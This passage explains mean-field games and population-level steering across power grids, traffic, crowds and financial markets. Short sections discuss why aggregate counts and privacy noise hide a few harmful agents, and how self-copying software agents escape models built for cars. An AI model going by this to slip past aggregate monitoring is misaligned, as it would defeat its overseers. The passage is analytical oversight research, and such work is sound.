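Solutions of the form λ^t satisfy λ² − λ + ks = 0. If ks is above ¼, the two roots are complex and each has size √(ks), so the excess oscillates, and the oscillations die out only if ks is below 1. Without the delay, ks = 1 would reach the target in one day. With the delay, the share on the narrow road cycles through 100%, 100%, 50%, 0%, 0% and 50%. A two-day delay lowers the limit on ks to about 0.62, and a ten-day delay to 0.15. An overseer with slow measurements therefore has to correct only a small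 fraction of the measured excess each day, even if the problem is urgent.

Feedback corrects a mistake about the drivers but not about the roads, so an even split still has to be the right target.

### One signal for a million machines

Electricity grids are the most developed engineering case. Supply has to match demand at every moment, which is harder with wind and solar power. Many appliances can help because they can run a little earlier or later without bothering anyone. In *Ancillary Service to the Grid Using Intelligent Deferrable Loads*, Meyn, Barooah and colleagues (2014) report that Florida Power and Light could already control appliances for 780,000 customers, but did so only three or four times a year. They designed a method for using pool pumps continuously to help balance the grid.

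The grid operator measures the share of pumps that are running and compares it with the share it wants. It then broadcasts a single number, ζ, equal to 20 times the current gap plus 4 times the sum of all gaps so far. The second term works like the self-correcting toll, which is also a running sum of past errors.

Each pump tracks whether it is on or off and for how long, and checks ζ every 30 minutes. When ζ is zero, a pump on a twelve-hour schedule has a 0.8% chance of switching at a check six hours after its last switch, a 9% chance after nine hours and a 50% chance after twelve. A positive ζ makes running pumps less likely to stop and idle ones more likely to start, and a negative ζ does the reverse. The adjusted probabilities maximise ζ times the expected running time, minus a penalty for departing from the pump's normal behaviour. The pump then switches at random with the adjusted probability.

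The random draws matter because pumps that all reacted to ζ in the same way could switch together and cause a spike in demand. With independent draws, the share of pumps running rises roughly in proportion to ζ. The pumps also check at staggered times, in twelve groups 150 seconds apart, so the operator doesn't have to wait half an hour to see a response.

Meyn and colleagues simulated a million pool pumps, each using one kilowatt when running. The target was a smoothed version of one week's balancing needs in the Bonneville region of the north-western United States, which stayed within 200 megawatts in either direction. In the simulation, total demand followed the target almost perfectly. Pumps that normally ran for twelve hours a day could raise or lower demand by as much as 500 megawatts. With an eight-hour schedule, they could raise it by 695 megawatts but lower it by only 305. When the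 operator asked for more than this, demand missed the target and kept missing it for a while after the request became feasible again, because the sum of past gaps between demand and target had grown too large. Limiting the requests to what the pumps could deliver solved the problem.

A broadcast target can also be needlessly disruptive. Suppose an aggregator, a company that manages many households' heating, wants to lower the average temperature from 21°C to 20°C. If it tells every heater to aim for 20°C, a home at 19°C warms up while one at 23°C cools down. Kizilkale, Salhab and Malhamé (2018), in *An Integral Control Formulation of Mean Field Game Based Large Scale Coordination*, instead make each heater balance moving towards 17°C, the lowest comfortable temperature, against staying at its starting temperature. The pull towards 17°C strengthens as long as the average is above 20°C. Their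 formulas imply that each home eventually moves a quarter of the way towards 17°C, so the home at 23°C settles around 21.5°C and the one at 19°C around 18.5°C.

In a simulation with 200 heaters, the average reached 20°C. In another run, the heaters started with wrong estimates of the average indoor temperature and the outside temperature, and the average stalled at 20.5°C. It reached 20°C after the heaters began updating the pull from the measured average. But the theory also allows an undesirable equilibrium in which the pull grows without limit, so Kizilkale and colleagues had to design an algorithm that finds the desired equilibrium.

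*Decentralized Charging Control of Large Populations of Plug-in Electric Vehicles*, by Ma, Callaway and Hiskens, describes a way for electric cars to plan a whole night's charging in advance. The utility broadcasts a forecast of other demand along with the cars' average charging plan. Each car replies with its cheapest plan, the utility averages the replies, and the process repeats. On its own, this process makes the plans swing back and forth between hours, like repeated best responses on two equal roads. A small penalty for departing from the average plan prevents this. If the cars are identical, the plans then settle at the cheapest outcome for the whole system, which fills the overnight dip in demand exactly.

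Ma and colleagues tested this on demand data from the American Midwest. Electric cars made up about 30% of vehicles, and each needed 10, 15 or 20 kilowatt-hours. Total demand was flat from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m., but the swings returned when they made the penalty much too small. *Decentralized Convergence to Nash Equilibria in Constrained Deterministic Mean Field Control* (2014) shows that the utility can avoid the swings even with a tiny penalty by damping its updates of the broadcast average.

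In *packetized energy management*, a coordinator accepts or refuses individual requests for power without knowing which devices sent them. *Powering Net-Zero 6G* (2026) describes how each device measures its own state, such as how full its battery is, and with some probability requests a fixed amount of power for a fixed time. If the coordinator accepts, the device runs for that time and then checks its state again. A device whose state leaves a set range stops making requests and returns to its ordinary controls. *Energy Internet via Packetized Management* (2018) cites a case study in which a thousand simulated water heaters followed a target this way without a noticeable loss of service.

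There is less field evidence. Most methods of this kind had been tried only in simulation before University of Michigan engineers recruited homeowners in Austin, Texas, according to the university's *Home AC units can balance the electrical grid without impacting comfort* (2025). The engineers concluded that home air conditioners can help balance the grid without affecting residents. In the Olympic Peninsula trial, devices bid for electricity, and demand had to stay within a real limit on the local power line. Knowledge Problem reports that the market kept demand within this limit, which varied between 500 and 1,500 kilowatts over the year.

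### Working out what the agents want

An overseer can use feedback to find a toll that works without learning why it works. To predict the effect of a change it hasn't tried, it needs to know more about the agents' costs. The problem of inferring these costs from the population's behaviour is called an *inverse mean-field game*.

Suppose a toll of 0.5 splits the drivers evenly. This could happen if s is 1 for everyone, or if half the drivers ignore tolls and the other half, with s = 4, avoid the narrow road. The two populations would also behave identically without a toll, since everyone would take the narrow road. But at a toll of 1, everyone in the first population would leave the narrow road, while the drivers who ignore tolls in the second would stay.

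*Inverse Problems for Costs and Controls in LQG MFGs* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2026) proves that different costs can produce identical behaviour in games with linear movement and quadratic costs. Even an observer who knows how actions move the agents and sees the exact paths of the population's average and spread may be unable to tell which costs the agents have. For example, doubling all of an agent's costs does not change what it does, but would halve the effect of a toll fixed in money. The overseer therefore cannot learn s by observing drivers who pay no toll, and has to try one.

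The agents' policy is easier to recover than their costs. An observer who sees the population start from enough different distributions can also work out how agents would behave from new starting points. In 100 numerical trials, Lambrecht and Laurière recovered costs that reproduced the population's path with a median error typically below 1%, although the estimated cost of effort was much less accurate. These trials used exact data, and noisy measurements are harder to work with.

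Additional information can remove the ambiguity. Liu, Mou and Zhang (2022), in *Inverse Problems for Mean Field Games*, prove that an observer who knows the agents' total cost can recover either the running cost or the final cost in a class of games, and both if the running cost doesn't change over time.

Another way is to consider only a limited family of possible objectives. Lambrecht and Laurière's *Bayesian Learning of Parametric Mean Field Games with Common Noise* (2026) does this for populations in which random shocks affect all agents at once. The method trains one model to find the equilibrium for every candidate set of parameters, simulates the population under each, and finds which parameters make the observed data most likely. In a game where agents choose where to be on a beach, it accurately recovered an unknown preference from 100 runs, using only the population distribution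 at five of the 20 time steps. In a harder game with ten unknown parameters, it recovered the general pattern of which places attracted agents from a single run. Both tests used simulated data from the same family of models that the method considered, so they don't show how well it would work if real agents' objectives fell outside that family.

### Steering without exposing individuals

Some steering requires private information, such as where each driver is going. Drivers may worry that others will learn it, or may lie to get a better route. In *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (2014), Michael Kearns and colleagues study a mediator that collects voluntary reports and replies with private recommendations. They require *joint differential privacy*, meaning that changing one agent's report barely changes the probabilities of the messages all the other agents receive. A lie then has little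 effect on what others do, so in a large game an agent gains almost nothing by lying. This privacy guarantee does not hide the reports from the mediator.

If the mediator publishes only a count, it can protect individuals by adding random noise to it. With noise of a suitable shape and a typical size of 1/ε, one agent's action changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. For ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.11 and the noise is about ten drivers, which is an error of a tenth of a percentage point among 10,000 drivers.

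Each published count weakens the privacy guarantee. To keep the same overall guarantee over 100 counts, the simplest method adds noise of about 1,000 drivers to each count. That is ten percentage points in a population of 10,000, but a tenth of a point in a population of a million. A controller can therefore steer a large population accurately while protecting privacy, at least when it uses measures that depend on many agents.

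### What totals hide

A total can be on target while individuals do badly. In *Individual risk in mean-field control models for decentralized control* (2014), 100,000 simulated pools together followed the grid's signal almost perfectly, but individual pools' cleaning times varied around an average of about 77.5 hours. Meyn and colleagues found the same problem and suggested letting a pump ignore the broadcast if its pool has had too much or too little cleaning over several days. In preliminary simulations, this had almost no effect on the total. The operator doesn't need to know which pools are dirty, because each pump can respond to its own pool's cleaning history.

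An agent that intends harm won't install such a safeguard. Suppose 100,000 agents each choose between two ordinary actions by tossing a coin, and five agents do something dangerous that the overseer's count records as one of those actions. The count typically varies by about 158 from chance alone, so a difference of five would not be noticeable. If the five continued, the overseer would need to average about 4,000 independent counts to reduce the typical error to 2.5 agents, and would also need to know the normal average exactly. With a million agents, the chance variation rises to 500. A fixed number of offenders therefore becomes harder to detect as the population grows, even though the share taking each action becomes more predictable.

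Protecting privacy has the same drawback. Suppose an alarm based on a count with ε = 0.1 goes off by mistake 1% of the time. If five agents misbehave, the privacy guarantee prevents the alarm from going off more than 1.65% of the time.

Small samples don't help much either. Inspecting 1,000 of the 100,000 agents at random gives about a 5% chance of finding at least one of the five. For a 95% chance, the overseer would have to inspect about 45,000.

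Counting the dangerous act separately is much more effective. If agents normally never open a certain password file, a single attempt stands out however many agents there are. But the overseer must know in advance which acts to count, and agents may find a harmful act that isn't on the list. A count also records an attempt only after it happens, so it cannot replace a gate that refuses the attempt. It doesn't identify the agent either, so the agent can try again elsewhere.

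## Road traffic and crowds

Traffic and crowds are the easiest populations for an overseer to measure, because cameras can record how densely they fill a road or platform. Drivers choose routes and speeds, pedestrians choose where to walk, and the resulting congestion affects what each does next.

### Choosing a route

In a road network, a driver chooses a road at every junction, so the state is the junction and the action is the next road. Suppose everyone travels from A to B through either C or D. The roads from A to C and from D to B are narrow, and each has a travel time equal to the share of all drivers using it. The roads from A to D and from C to B are wide and always take 1. In equilibrium, half the drivers take each route, and every trip takes 1.5.

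Now the city opens a link from C to D that takes 0.25. If a share z of the drivers use the link, each narrow road carries (1 + z)/2. A driver at C can stay on the wide road, which takes 1, or take the link and the second narrow road, which together take 0.25 + (1 + z)/2. The two options take the same time when z = ½. In the new equilibrium, three quarters of the drivers go to C, two thirds of those take the link, and every trip takes 1.75. The link has made everyone slower, as in Braess's paradox. A toll of 0.25 on the link would stop drivers from using it and bring the travel time back to 1.5.

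The equilibrium is also accurate for small populations. If N drivers all follow this policy, choosing independently at random, each has an expected travel time of 1.75 + 0.375/N. The best any one of them could achieve by changing policy is 1.75 + 0.25/N. A driver could save about 0.006 with 20 vehicles and about 0.001 with 100. The possible saving is this small because travel times rise linearly with traffic and drivers can't see one another.

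Commuters who find the equilibrium by trial and error may not all benefit from a new route at the same time. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) simulates commuters who estimate each route's cost, update the estimate after every trip, and usually take the route with the lowest estimate but sometimes try another at random. One of the simulated networks is a simplified Amsterdam metro with 100 passengers starting in the west and 100 in the east. Without the North–South line, which opened in 2018, the total cost in equilibrium is 9,700, and the two groups' average costs differ by 27. With the line, the total falls to 7,349 and the difference to 13.75.

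Both equilibria are also social optima, but Michailidis and colleagues find that an expansion like the new line can increase inequality while commuters are still learning, even as it makes the network more efficient. Groups that learn faster get more of the benefit from the new routes before the others adapt. An overseer who compares only the equilibria would miss this inequality.

### Choosing a speed

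On a single road, the state is a car's position x and the action is its speed u, measured as a fraction of the speed on an empty road. Let ρ be the density of traffic around the car, where 1 means bumper to bumper. A simple cost per unit of time is

½u² − u + ρu.

The first term represents fuel and effort, the second is the benefit of making progress, and the third is the congestion term, which penalizes speed more when other cars are close. A driver who considers only the present chooses u = 1 − ρ. This is the straight-line relation between speed and density that the traffic engineer Bruce Greenshields proposed in the 1930s.

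A driver who plans ahead also considers V(x, t), the lowest cost still to come, and chooses

u = 1 − ρ − ∂V/∂x.

Near the back of a jam, V rises as the car moves forward, so the driver slows down early. If the density is 0.3 and the slope of V is 0.1, she drives at 0.6 instead of 0.7. The equation for V again runs backward in time, while the density runs forward according to

∂ρ/∂t + ∂(ρu)/∂x = 0,

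which states that cars neither appear nor vanish along the road. If traffic is spread evenly around a ring road, V is flat and everyone drives at 1 − ρ in equilibrium. A finite number of evenly spaced cars with the same average density would do exactly the same.

Removing cars raises speeds much more on a crowded road than on a quiet one. Cutting the number of vehicles by a tenth increases the speed by 2.5% at a density of 0.2 and by 23% at a density of 0.7.

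The model can't explain stop-and-go waves, in which traffic repeatedly slows and speeds up without an accident or bottleneck. If all drivers immediately adopt the speed 1 − ρ, a dense patch of traffic may move along the road but never becomes denser. Real drivers take time to adjust. In the *optimal velocity model*, a driver's acceleration is α times the difference between the speed she wants given the gap ahead and her current speed. Steady traffic is stable only if each extra metre of gap raises the desired speed by less than α/2. Otherwise each driver overreacts slightly to the one in front, and a small disturbance grows as it passes backward from car to car.

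On a ring of N cars, the limit is α/2 times 1/cos²(π/N). This is 53% higher than α/2 for five cars but only 2% higher for 22, so a fairly small ring is enough to study waves that occur in a long line of traffic.

### A hundred controlled cars near Nashville

*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes an experiment of this kind, with 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres long. In one run, the cars started evenly spaced, but a wave was present after 93 seconds. Researchers then switched one car to automatic speed control, which damped the wave. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), a single controlled car also improved fuel economy and reduced heavy braking.

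In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium, led by university researchers, tried this on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, describe the test, which put 100 controlled cars into the morning rush hour. A central planner combined the cars' reports, sent every second, with commercial traffic data that arrived about three minutes late. It sent each car a target speed over the mobile network, and software in each car adjusted the cruise control towards this target while keeping a safe distance. The consortium hired more than 150 drivers to steer the cars and take over when necessary, and 276 roadside cameras tracked every vehicle along four miles of road.

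The controlled cars did not remove the waves, and Lee and colleagues had not expected them to, because the cars made up a small share of the traffic. Drivers had the controllers on only 38% of the time on 16 November. This rose to 78% the next day as drivers grew more comfortable with the system and communication became more reliable. One wave on the first day shrank as two active cars passed through it, grew as four inactive cars passed through, and shrank again when several more active cars arrived. Fuel use was high in one stretch where all the controllers were off.

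These observations suggest that the controllers helped, but they don't show how much. The consortium did not randomly assign periods with and without control, and drivers may have switched off the controllers because traffic was already bad. The project's CPS-VO page, *Congestion Impacts Reduction via CAV-in-the-loop Lagrangian Energy Smoothing (CIRCLES)*, gives potential energy savings of at least 10%, but Lee and colleagues' first results do not include an estimate of the overall saving.

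Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, took a more precise measurement for one of the 100 cars, a Toyota RAV4, as it drove through a single wave in one of the highway's four lanes. Its controller aimed for a steady speed instead of copying every change by the car ahead. The variance of speeds was 19.6 m²/s² among vehicles up to 1,400 metres in front of the car and 9.4 m²/s², or 52% lower, among those up to 400 metres behind it. In a lane without a controlled car, the wave continued through the whole region.

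The effect faded after about 600 metres. When Hayat and colleagues included vehicles up to 1,400 metres behind the controlled car, the variance was 5% higher than in front of it. They expected controlled cars to make up about 1 to 3% of the traffic, so each had 30 to 100 other vehicles around it. A controlled car can smooth the traffic close behind it, but it is unclear how many would be needed to smooth a whole highway.

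The drivers behind the RAV4 did not have to know about the experiment or agree to take part, because the speed of the car in front limited theirs unless they changed lanes.

### New York's congestion charge

Since 5 January 2025, New York has tried to reduce congestion by charging most cars that enter Manhattan south of 60th Street $9 a day, or a quarter of that overnight. Trucks and buses pay between $14.40 and $21.60. The charge is a large test of whether a common price can change a population's behaviour, although it wasn't designed as a mean-field game and no equilibrium calculation adjusts it from day to day.

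The best estimates of how New York's congestion charge affected speeds come from Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, which uses data from Google Maps. They use traffic in other large cities, such as Philadelphia, Boston and Chicago, to estimate what New York's speeds would have been without the charge. Comparing speeds in January with those in previous months would be misleading, because speeds also depend on the weather and the season. In the latest version of the study, the charge raised speeds inside the zone by 11%, with little effect on consumer spending, foot traffic or air quality. The first version, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, covered only the first two months and put the increase at 15%.

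Theory does not predict whether traffic will rise or fall outside the zone. Fewer people may drive into the city, which would free up the roads leading there, or drivers may crowd the roads around the zone to avoid paying. In a survey before the charge began, 90% of economists expected congestion to fall substantially in the zone, but most were unsure about the roads just outside it. Elsewhere, traffic had fallen on unpriced roads leading into central London but risen on some alternative roads in Milan.

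In New York, speeds outside the zone rose, most on roads that many drivers had used to reach it. Drivers gained only a little on each unpriced trip, but there are so many of these trips that they account for most of the total benefit to drivers. However, average speeds within the Bronx fell by 2.5% in the first two months, while trips from there to the zone became faster.

Cook and colleagues attribute the large gains to steep congestion functions, meaning that a small fall in traffic produced a large rise in speed. For example, traffic density fell by a similar amount on the Queensboro Bridge and in the Holland Tunnel, but speeds rose by over five miles per hour more on the bridge than in the tunnel. An overseer therefore can't predict how much time a price will save just from knowing how many drivers it will remove.

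Traffic volumes fell by about as much as speeds rose. MTA's *ICYMI* (2026), a statement from the transport authority that runs the charge, reports that 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year, a fall of 11%. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. Vehicle miles in the zone fell less, by 7.1%, according to the authority's evaluation as reported in CiTTi Magazine's *New York congestion pricing cuts Manhattan traffic by 11% in first year*.

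Simple year-on-year comparisons show smaller increases in speed than Cook and colleagues' study. The authority's evaluation found speeds 4.6% higher than a year earlier, but its measure includes roads exempt from the charge. A US Transportation Research Board presentation gives an average of 8.50 miles per hour in 2025 for trips entirely within the zone, compared with 8.45 in 2024. These smaller increases are compatible with the study's result if traffic would otherwise have slowed, but the figures also cover different roads and trips. The evidence that the charge reduced traffic is stronger than the evidence for any single speed figure.

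Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026) use another method in *Congestion Pricing and Emergency Medical Service Response*. They compare areas near the zone's boundary because the fire department had also begun requiring ambulances to go to the nearest hospital. They find that total ambulance travel times fell by 63 to 70 seconds, or 5 to 6%, with little sign that the problem had moved to adjacent areas. Streetsblog NYC's *Report Shows Yet Another Benefit to Congestion Pricing* (2026) quotes their finding that counts near the boundary fell by about 21% for passenger vehicles and 18% for trucks.

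The charge reduced traffic even though it differs in important ways from a toll equal to the harm a driver causes. A driver who crosses the zone once pays as much as one who drives around it all day. Taxi passengers pay only $0.75 per trip, and Cook and colleagues cite an argument by Ostrovsky and Yang that this is too low, because a taxi trip probably causes as much congestion as a trip by private car. The system also has to recognise individual cars, since it charges them once a day however often they enter.

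### Congestion and aversion in crowds

Pedestrians can move in any direction, so their state is a position on a plane. In 2011, Aimé Lachapelle and Marie-Therese Wolfram studied two ways in which density can affect a walker's costs. *Congestion* makes moving through a crowd harder, so the cost per second of walking at speed v might be ½(1 + m)v², where m is the local density. *Aversion* makes being in a crowd unpleasant, even for someone standing still, and adds a cost such as g × m per second.

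With only the congestion term, a person can wait in a crowd without penalty until it thins out, whereas someone with a strong aversion to crowds will take a detour or leave. If two groups walk towards each other and people mind the other group's density more than their own group's, each person does better by following others going the same way. The groups can then separate into lanes without anyone directing them.

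Older models often left out this kind of planning. *Modelling Crowd Dynamics* (2011) describes cellular automata, which divide the floor into cells and move each person by a rule that depends on the current situation. It contrasts them with work by Serge Hoogendoorn and Piet Bovy, who modelled pedestrians as players in a game who predict what their neighbours will do.

An evacuation shows why prediction matters. Suppose 200 people are in a hall, 10 seconds' walk from one door and 30 seconds' walk from another. Each door lets two people through per second, and people reach the front of a queue in random order. If everyone goes to the nearer door, the average time to get out is 60 seconds, and the last person leaves after 110 seconds.

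If people anticipate the queues, 140 go to the nearer door and 60 to the farther one. Both groups then take 45 seconds on average, so nobody gains by switching, and the hall is empty after 80 seconds. A planner would send 20 more people to the farther door, which would lower the average only to 44 seconds but empty the hall after 70. Anticipation therefore provides most of the benefit a planner could, as long as people know about both doors and can judge how long the queues will be. In smoke or panic they may not, and a sign pointing to the farther door could then help more than any incentive.

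### Grains or players

*Pedestrians in static crowds are not grains, but game players* (Bonnemain, Butano and colleagues, 2022) examines whether people plan ahead over a few metres and a few seconds. It tests three models against controlled experiments in which a cylindrical intruder moved through a dense, standing crowd of about 2.5 people per square metre. The crowd opened in front of the intruder and behind it and became denser at its sides, because people mostly stepped sideways and then returned. A crowd of protesters in Hong Kong made way for an ambulance similarly.

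The first model treated people as grains, simulated as vibrating disks. The intruder pushed the disks forward, so they piled up in front of it. Bonnemain and colleagues note that a widely used pedestrian model based on repulsive forces has the same fault. In the second model, people predicted their next collision by assuming that everyone would keep their current velocity. This opened a space ahead of the intruder, but people mostly walked away from the intruder instead of stepping aside.

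The third model was a mean-field game. Each person incurred a penalty proportional to the square of their speed, another for being in a dense part of the crowd, and a prohibitive one for being where the intruder was. They minimised the total over the whole period instead of reacting to the next collision. This model produced the sideways steps and the nearly symmetrical gaps in front and behind.

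A rough calculation explains the difference. Suppose the intruder moves at one metre per second, and a pedestrian incurs a penalty of ½v² per second for moving at speed v and 1 per second for standing in the denser crowd beside the intruder's path. Walking ahead of the intruder for 20 seconds gives a total penalty of 10. Stepping half a metre aside in one second, waiting for three and stepping back gives 3.25. But over the first two seconds, the penalty is 1 for walking ahead and 1.125 for stepping aside, so a pedestrian who looks only two seconds ahead walks ahead of the intruder.

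The mean-field game fitted best, but Bonnemain and colleagues chose its two main parameters to match the experiments and judged the fit by the overall pattern of density and movement. They also acknowledge that other collision-avoidance models or settings might give different results. The experiments are good evidence that people look beyond the next collision, but they do not show that people calculate an equilibrium.

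The same kind of model, given a different layout and a reward for boarding, reproduced a scene on a metro platform in Lyon. People near the doors squeezed into a crowded carriage while others waited for the next train. Those farther from the doors waited because the penalty for pushing through the crowd outweighed the reward for boarding, so Bonnemain and colleagues did not have to program anyone to wait.

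### What software agents have in common with cars

Physical limits make populations of cars and pedestrians easier to model. They take up space, move continuously, and their number doesn't grow as they travel. Software agents also face limits, such as a fixed number of processors or a cap on requests to a service, and these can cause congestion much as a narrow road does. But an agent can switch to an unrelated task in a single step. If it can also start copies of itself, the equation that conserves the number of cars no longer applies, and the model needs a separate term for new agents.

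Traffic also changes slowly enough for an overseer to respond. The Nashville planner could use data that were three minutes old, and New York could leave its price unchanged for a year. Software agents can act on a shared message within seconds, so an overseer would have to slow them down, for example by limiting how often they can act.

Software agents may be easier to measure than road traffic. An operator can log every request on its own systems without building 276 camera positions along a road, though it can't see what the same agents do elsewhere. But density on a road is closely tied to the delay the overseer wants to reduce, whereas the number of agents exchanging messages doesn't show whether they are solving a task or planning an attack. Lambrecht and Laurière have applied their method for inferring agents' objectives to public electricity-market data as well as simulations, which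 suggests that population-level records can be useful in real settings.

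## Financial markets

In a financial market, agents affect one another through prices and debts. A fund that sells a large holding lowers the price for every other seller, and a depositor who withdraws money leaves less for those who come later. Researchers have modeled both situations, as well as lending between banks, as mean-field games.

### Selling in a crowd

Selling a large holding quickly worsens the price a fund gets, while selling it slowly exposes the fund to price changes for longer. The usual theory treats the rest of the market as background noise. *Mean Field Game of Controls and An Application To Trade Crowding* (Cardaliaguet and Lehalle, 2016) instead models it as a population of traders who all face the same trade-off.

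Let Q be a trader's remaining holding and v the rate at which it changes, which is negative for a seller. If μ is the average of v over all traders, the price S follows

dS = αμ dt + σ dW.

Here α measures how strongly net trading moves the price for everyone, and W is random news. Trading at rate v also costs the trader κv² per unit of time, holding Q carries a risk penalty of φQ², and anything unsold at time T incurs a final penalty. The mean field is the average of the traders' actions rather than their states.

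Suppose a trader has a forecast of μ. A holding of Q then gains αμQ in expected value per unit of time, which is a loss when others are selling. The best path satisfies

2κQ″ = 2φQ − αμ,

where Q″ is the rate at which v changes. Averaging over the population turns Q into the average holding E, and the forecast is right only if μ = E′. The equilibrium therefore solves

2κE″ + αE′ − 2φE = 0.

If there is plenty of time to sell, E shrinks almost exactly like e^(−λt), with λ = α/(4κ) + √(φ/κ + α²/(16κ²)).

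With the reference values of Cardaliaguet and Lehalle (α = 0.4, κ = 0.2, φ = 0.1 and T = 5), traders have about 25% of their holdings left at time 1. They have 43% left if α is 0.1 and 49% if α is zero. Crowding makes everyone sell sooner, because each trader wants to sell before the others push the price down.

Traders as a group gain nothing from this race. The total fall in price depends on how much they sell, not when, so a planner would have identical traders sell almost as if α were zero. The combined cost of fast trading and risk is about 22% higher in equilibrium than under that plan.

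Traders who own no shares also join the race to sell, because they can profit by selling borrowed shares early and buying them back later at a lower price. A trader who still has shares to sell while most others are buying can sell them slowly.

Traders don't know μ in advance, but they can learn it, even if they don't know that they are playing a game. Suppose they measure the net flow each day, with some error, and use a running average of the measurements as their estimate, as in fictitious play. Cardaliaguet and Lehalle prove that if α is small enough, the estimates end up close to the equilibrium flow, and the remaining gap is proportional to the measurement error.

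### Lending between banks

In *Mean Field Games and Systemic Risk*, Carmona, Fouque and Sun (2013) model N banks that lend to one another. If X_i is the logarithm of bank i's cash reserves and X̄ is the average over all banks, then

dX_i = [a(X̄ − X_i) + u_i] dt + σ(ρ dW₀ + √(1 − ρ²) dW_i).

The term containing a represents lending from banks with above-average reserves to banks with below-average ones, and u_i is the rate at which bank i borrows from the central bank. W_i is independent noise from bank i's customers, and W₀ is noise common to all banks.

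In an example with ten banks, each bank starts with reserves of zero and defaults if its reserves reach −0.7 before time 1. There is no common noise or central bank, and σ = 1. Without lending, each bank has a 48% chance of defaulting. With lending at a = 10, a bank's reserves typically stay within about 0.22 of the average, and in most simulations no bank defaults.

But lending can't protect the average itself, because every loan lowers one bank's reserves as it raises another's. The chance that the average reaches −0.7 is

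2Φ(−0.7 / √(ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/N)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Without common noise, this is about 3% for ten banks, whatever the lending rate, and about one in 100,000 for forty. When it does happen, strong lending brings nearly all the banks down together.

Common noise, meaning shocks that hit all banks at once, removes most of the protection that comes from having many banks. If ρ = 0.5, a quarter of the variance in each bank's shocks is shared, and the chance of a systemic event is 22% with ten banks. It falls only to 16% as the number of banks grows without limit.

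Each bank also chooses u_i, balancing the cost of dealing with the central bank against the cost of being far from the average. A regulator sets a parameter q, and a higher q means lower fees. In the equilibrium for a large population, u_i = (q + η)(X̄ − X_i), where η is found by solving an equation backward in time. The central bank therefore has the same effect as faster lending between the banks. For one set of costs, with a = 1 and a distant final date, the effective lending rate is 1.73 when q = 0 and 2.24 when q = 1.

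These central-bank loans also cancel out across the population, so the regulator's fee does not affect the chance of a system-wide failure. Cooperation would not reduce that chance either. Carmona and colleagues show that banks choosing a common policy together would settle on the same one they would choose independently, and the model's costs penalise a bank only for its distance from the average, not for a fall in the average.

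This model gives all banks equal weight. *Applications of Mean Field Games in Financial Engineering and Economic Theory* (2020) notes that this is unrealistic when some banks are too big to fail. In *Large Banks and Systemic Risk*, Chang, Firoozi and Benatia (2023) add one large bank to a population of small ones. In their simulations, the large bank stabilizes the market if it is not too large, but its default can dramatically raise the risk of system-wide failure.

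### Bank runs

Depositors in *Mean field games of timing and models for bank runs*, by Carmona, Delarue and Lacker (2016), make only one decision, which is when to leave. Their deposits add up to 1. The bank's assets have a market value of B, but would fetch only L(B) in a hurried sale, and the bank can borrow up to L(B) to repay people who leave. If a share m of the deposits has already gone, a depositor with a deposit of D who leaves now receives

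min(D, max(0, L(B) − m)).

Depositors earn extra interest by staying, so they want to leave as late as they safely can. As before, an equilibrium is a forecast that the agents' best responses reproduce, but the forecast of m now depends on the path of B.

Unlike congestion, which gives drivers a reason to avoid a road, withdrawals from a bank give the remaining depositors a reason to withdraw too. Suppose deposits started at 1 and L(B) has fallen to 0.9. After 30% of deposits have been withdrawn, the bank has 0.6 left to cover the 0.7 it still owes, or 86%. After 80% have been withdrawn, it has 0.1 left to cover 0.2, or 50%.

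If everyone can see B, the only equilibrium is for all depositors to run as soon as L(B) falls to 1. For example, if a hurried sale would raise 80% of market value, the run starts when B is 1.25, although the bank's assets are still worth 25% more than its deposits. Everyone gets their money back, because they all leave at the last moment when the bank can pay them in full. Carmona and colleagues acknowledge that in real bank runs most depositors usually lose a lot.

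In a more realistic version, each depositor sees B with some independent noise, so they may leave at different times. In the hardest case, they also can't see how many others have left. Carmona and colleagues prove that equilibria still exist, and that these are approximate equilibria when the number of depositors is large but finite.

### Fits to market data

The trade-crowding model has had the most detailed test. It implies that traders' flows add to the normal variation in prices, so prices should vary more at times of day when net trading varies more. Lehalle and Mouzouni (2019), in *A Mean Field Game of Portfolio Trading*, checked this using five-minute data on 176 US stocks throughout 2014. For each stock, they calculated how much net trading and price changes varied from day to day in each five-minute slot. The correlation between the two was strongly positive for almost all the stocks,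 including Intel (84%), Apple (90%) and Google (94%).

Volatility is usually high in the morning and lowest at around 1 p.m. This daily curve was flatter among observations with small net flows, as the model predicts.

These results fit the model, but they don't show that traders are playing its equilibrium. News can cause both heavy trading and large price changes, which would produce a similar correlation. In the regression for Google, the part of the variance not due to trading was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which is hard to believe for a company that is often in the news.

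Lehalle and Mouzouni then fitted the full model to Google and Apple in what they call a toy calibration. They chose five parameters to match the curves, fixed the underlying variance at 20% of the average and shifted the simulated curves upward by 30% of it. The fitted curves resemble the real ones, but this is weak evidence for the model because they made so many adjustments and did not test it on other data.

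*DEX Specs* (2024) fits a mean-field game to a decentralised currency exchange, where users supply the money that others trade against. It searches for a mix of user types whose best responses reproduce the observed pattern of supply, so a close match is weak evidence that the model is right. The fitted types could still be useful for predicting how users would respond to a new fee.

Thöni, Efroni and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Parameter Calibration for Finite-State Mean Field Games*, describe fitting such games to population data as largely unexplored. Their method learns the hidden parameters from how the population distribution changes over time. It predicts better than a model without strategic agents, but they tested it on urban mobility data rather than market data. New financial models still often rely on simulation alone. *Mean Field Games of Optimal Trading with an SPDE Model*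 (2026), for example, uses no market data.

### What a regulator can change

A transaction tax can slow the traders' race to sell. In the trade-crowding model, a tax of τv² has the same effect as raising κ by τ. With the reference values, a tax of 0.28v² slows the traders to the planner's speed. Trading and risk then cost them 18% less than in the untaxed equilibrium if the regulator returns the revenue to them equally, but 39% more if it keeps the revenue.

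A flat tax per share would barely slow the race, because traders who have to sell everything pay the same amount at any speed. It would discourage only those who sell in order to buy back. The tax on v² does slow sellers, but a trader who splits an order evenly between two accounts halves the tax, so the regulator has to know which accounts belong to the same trader.

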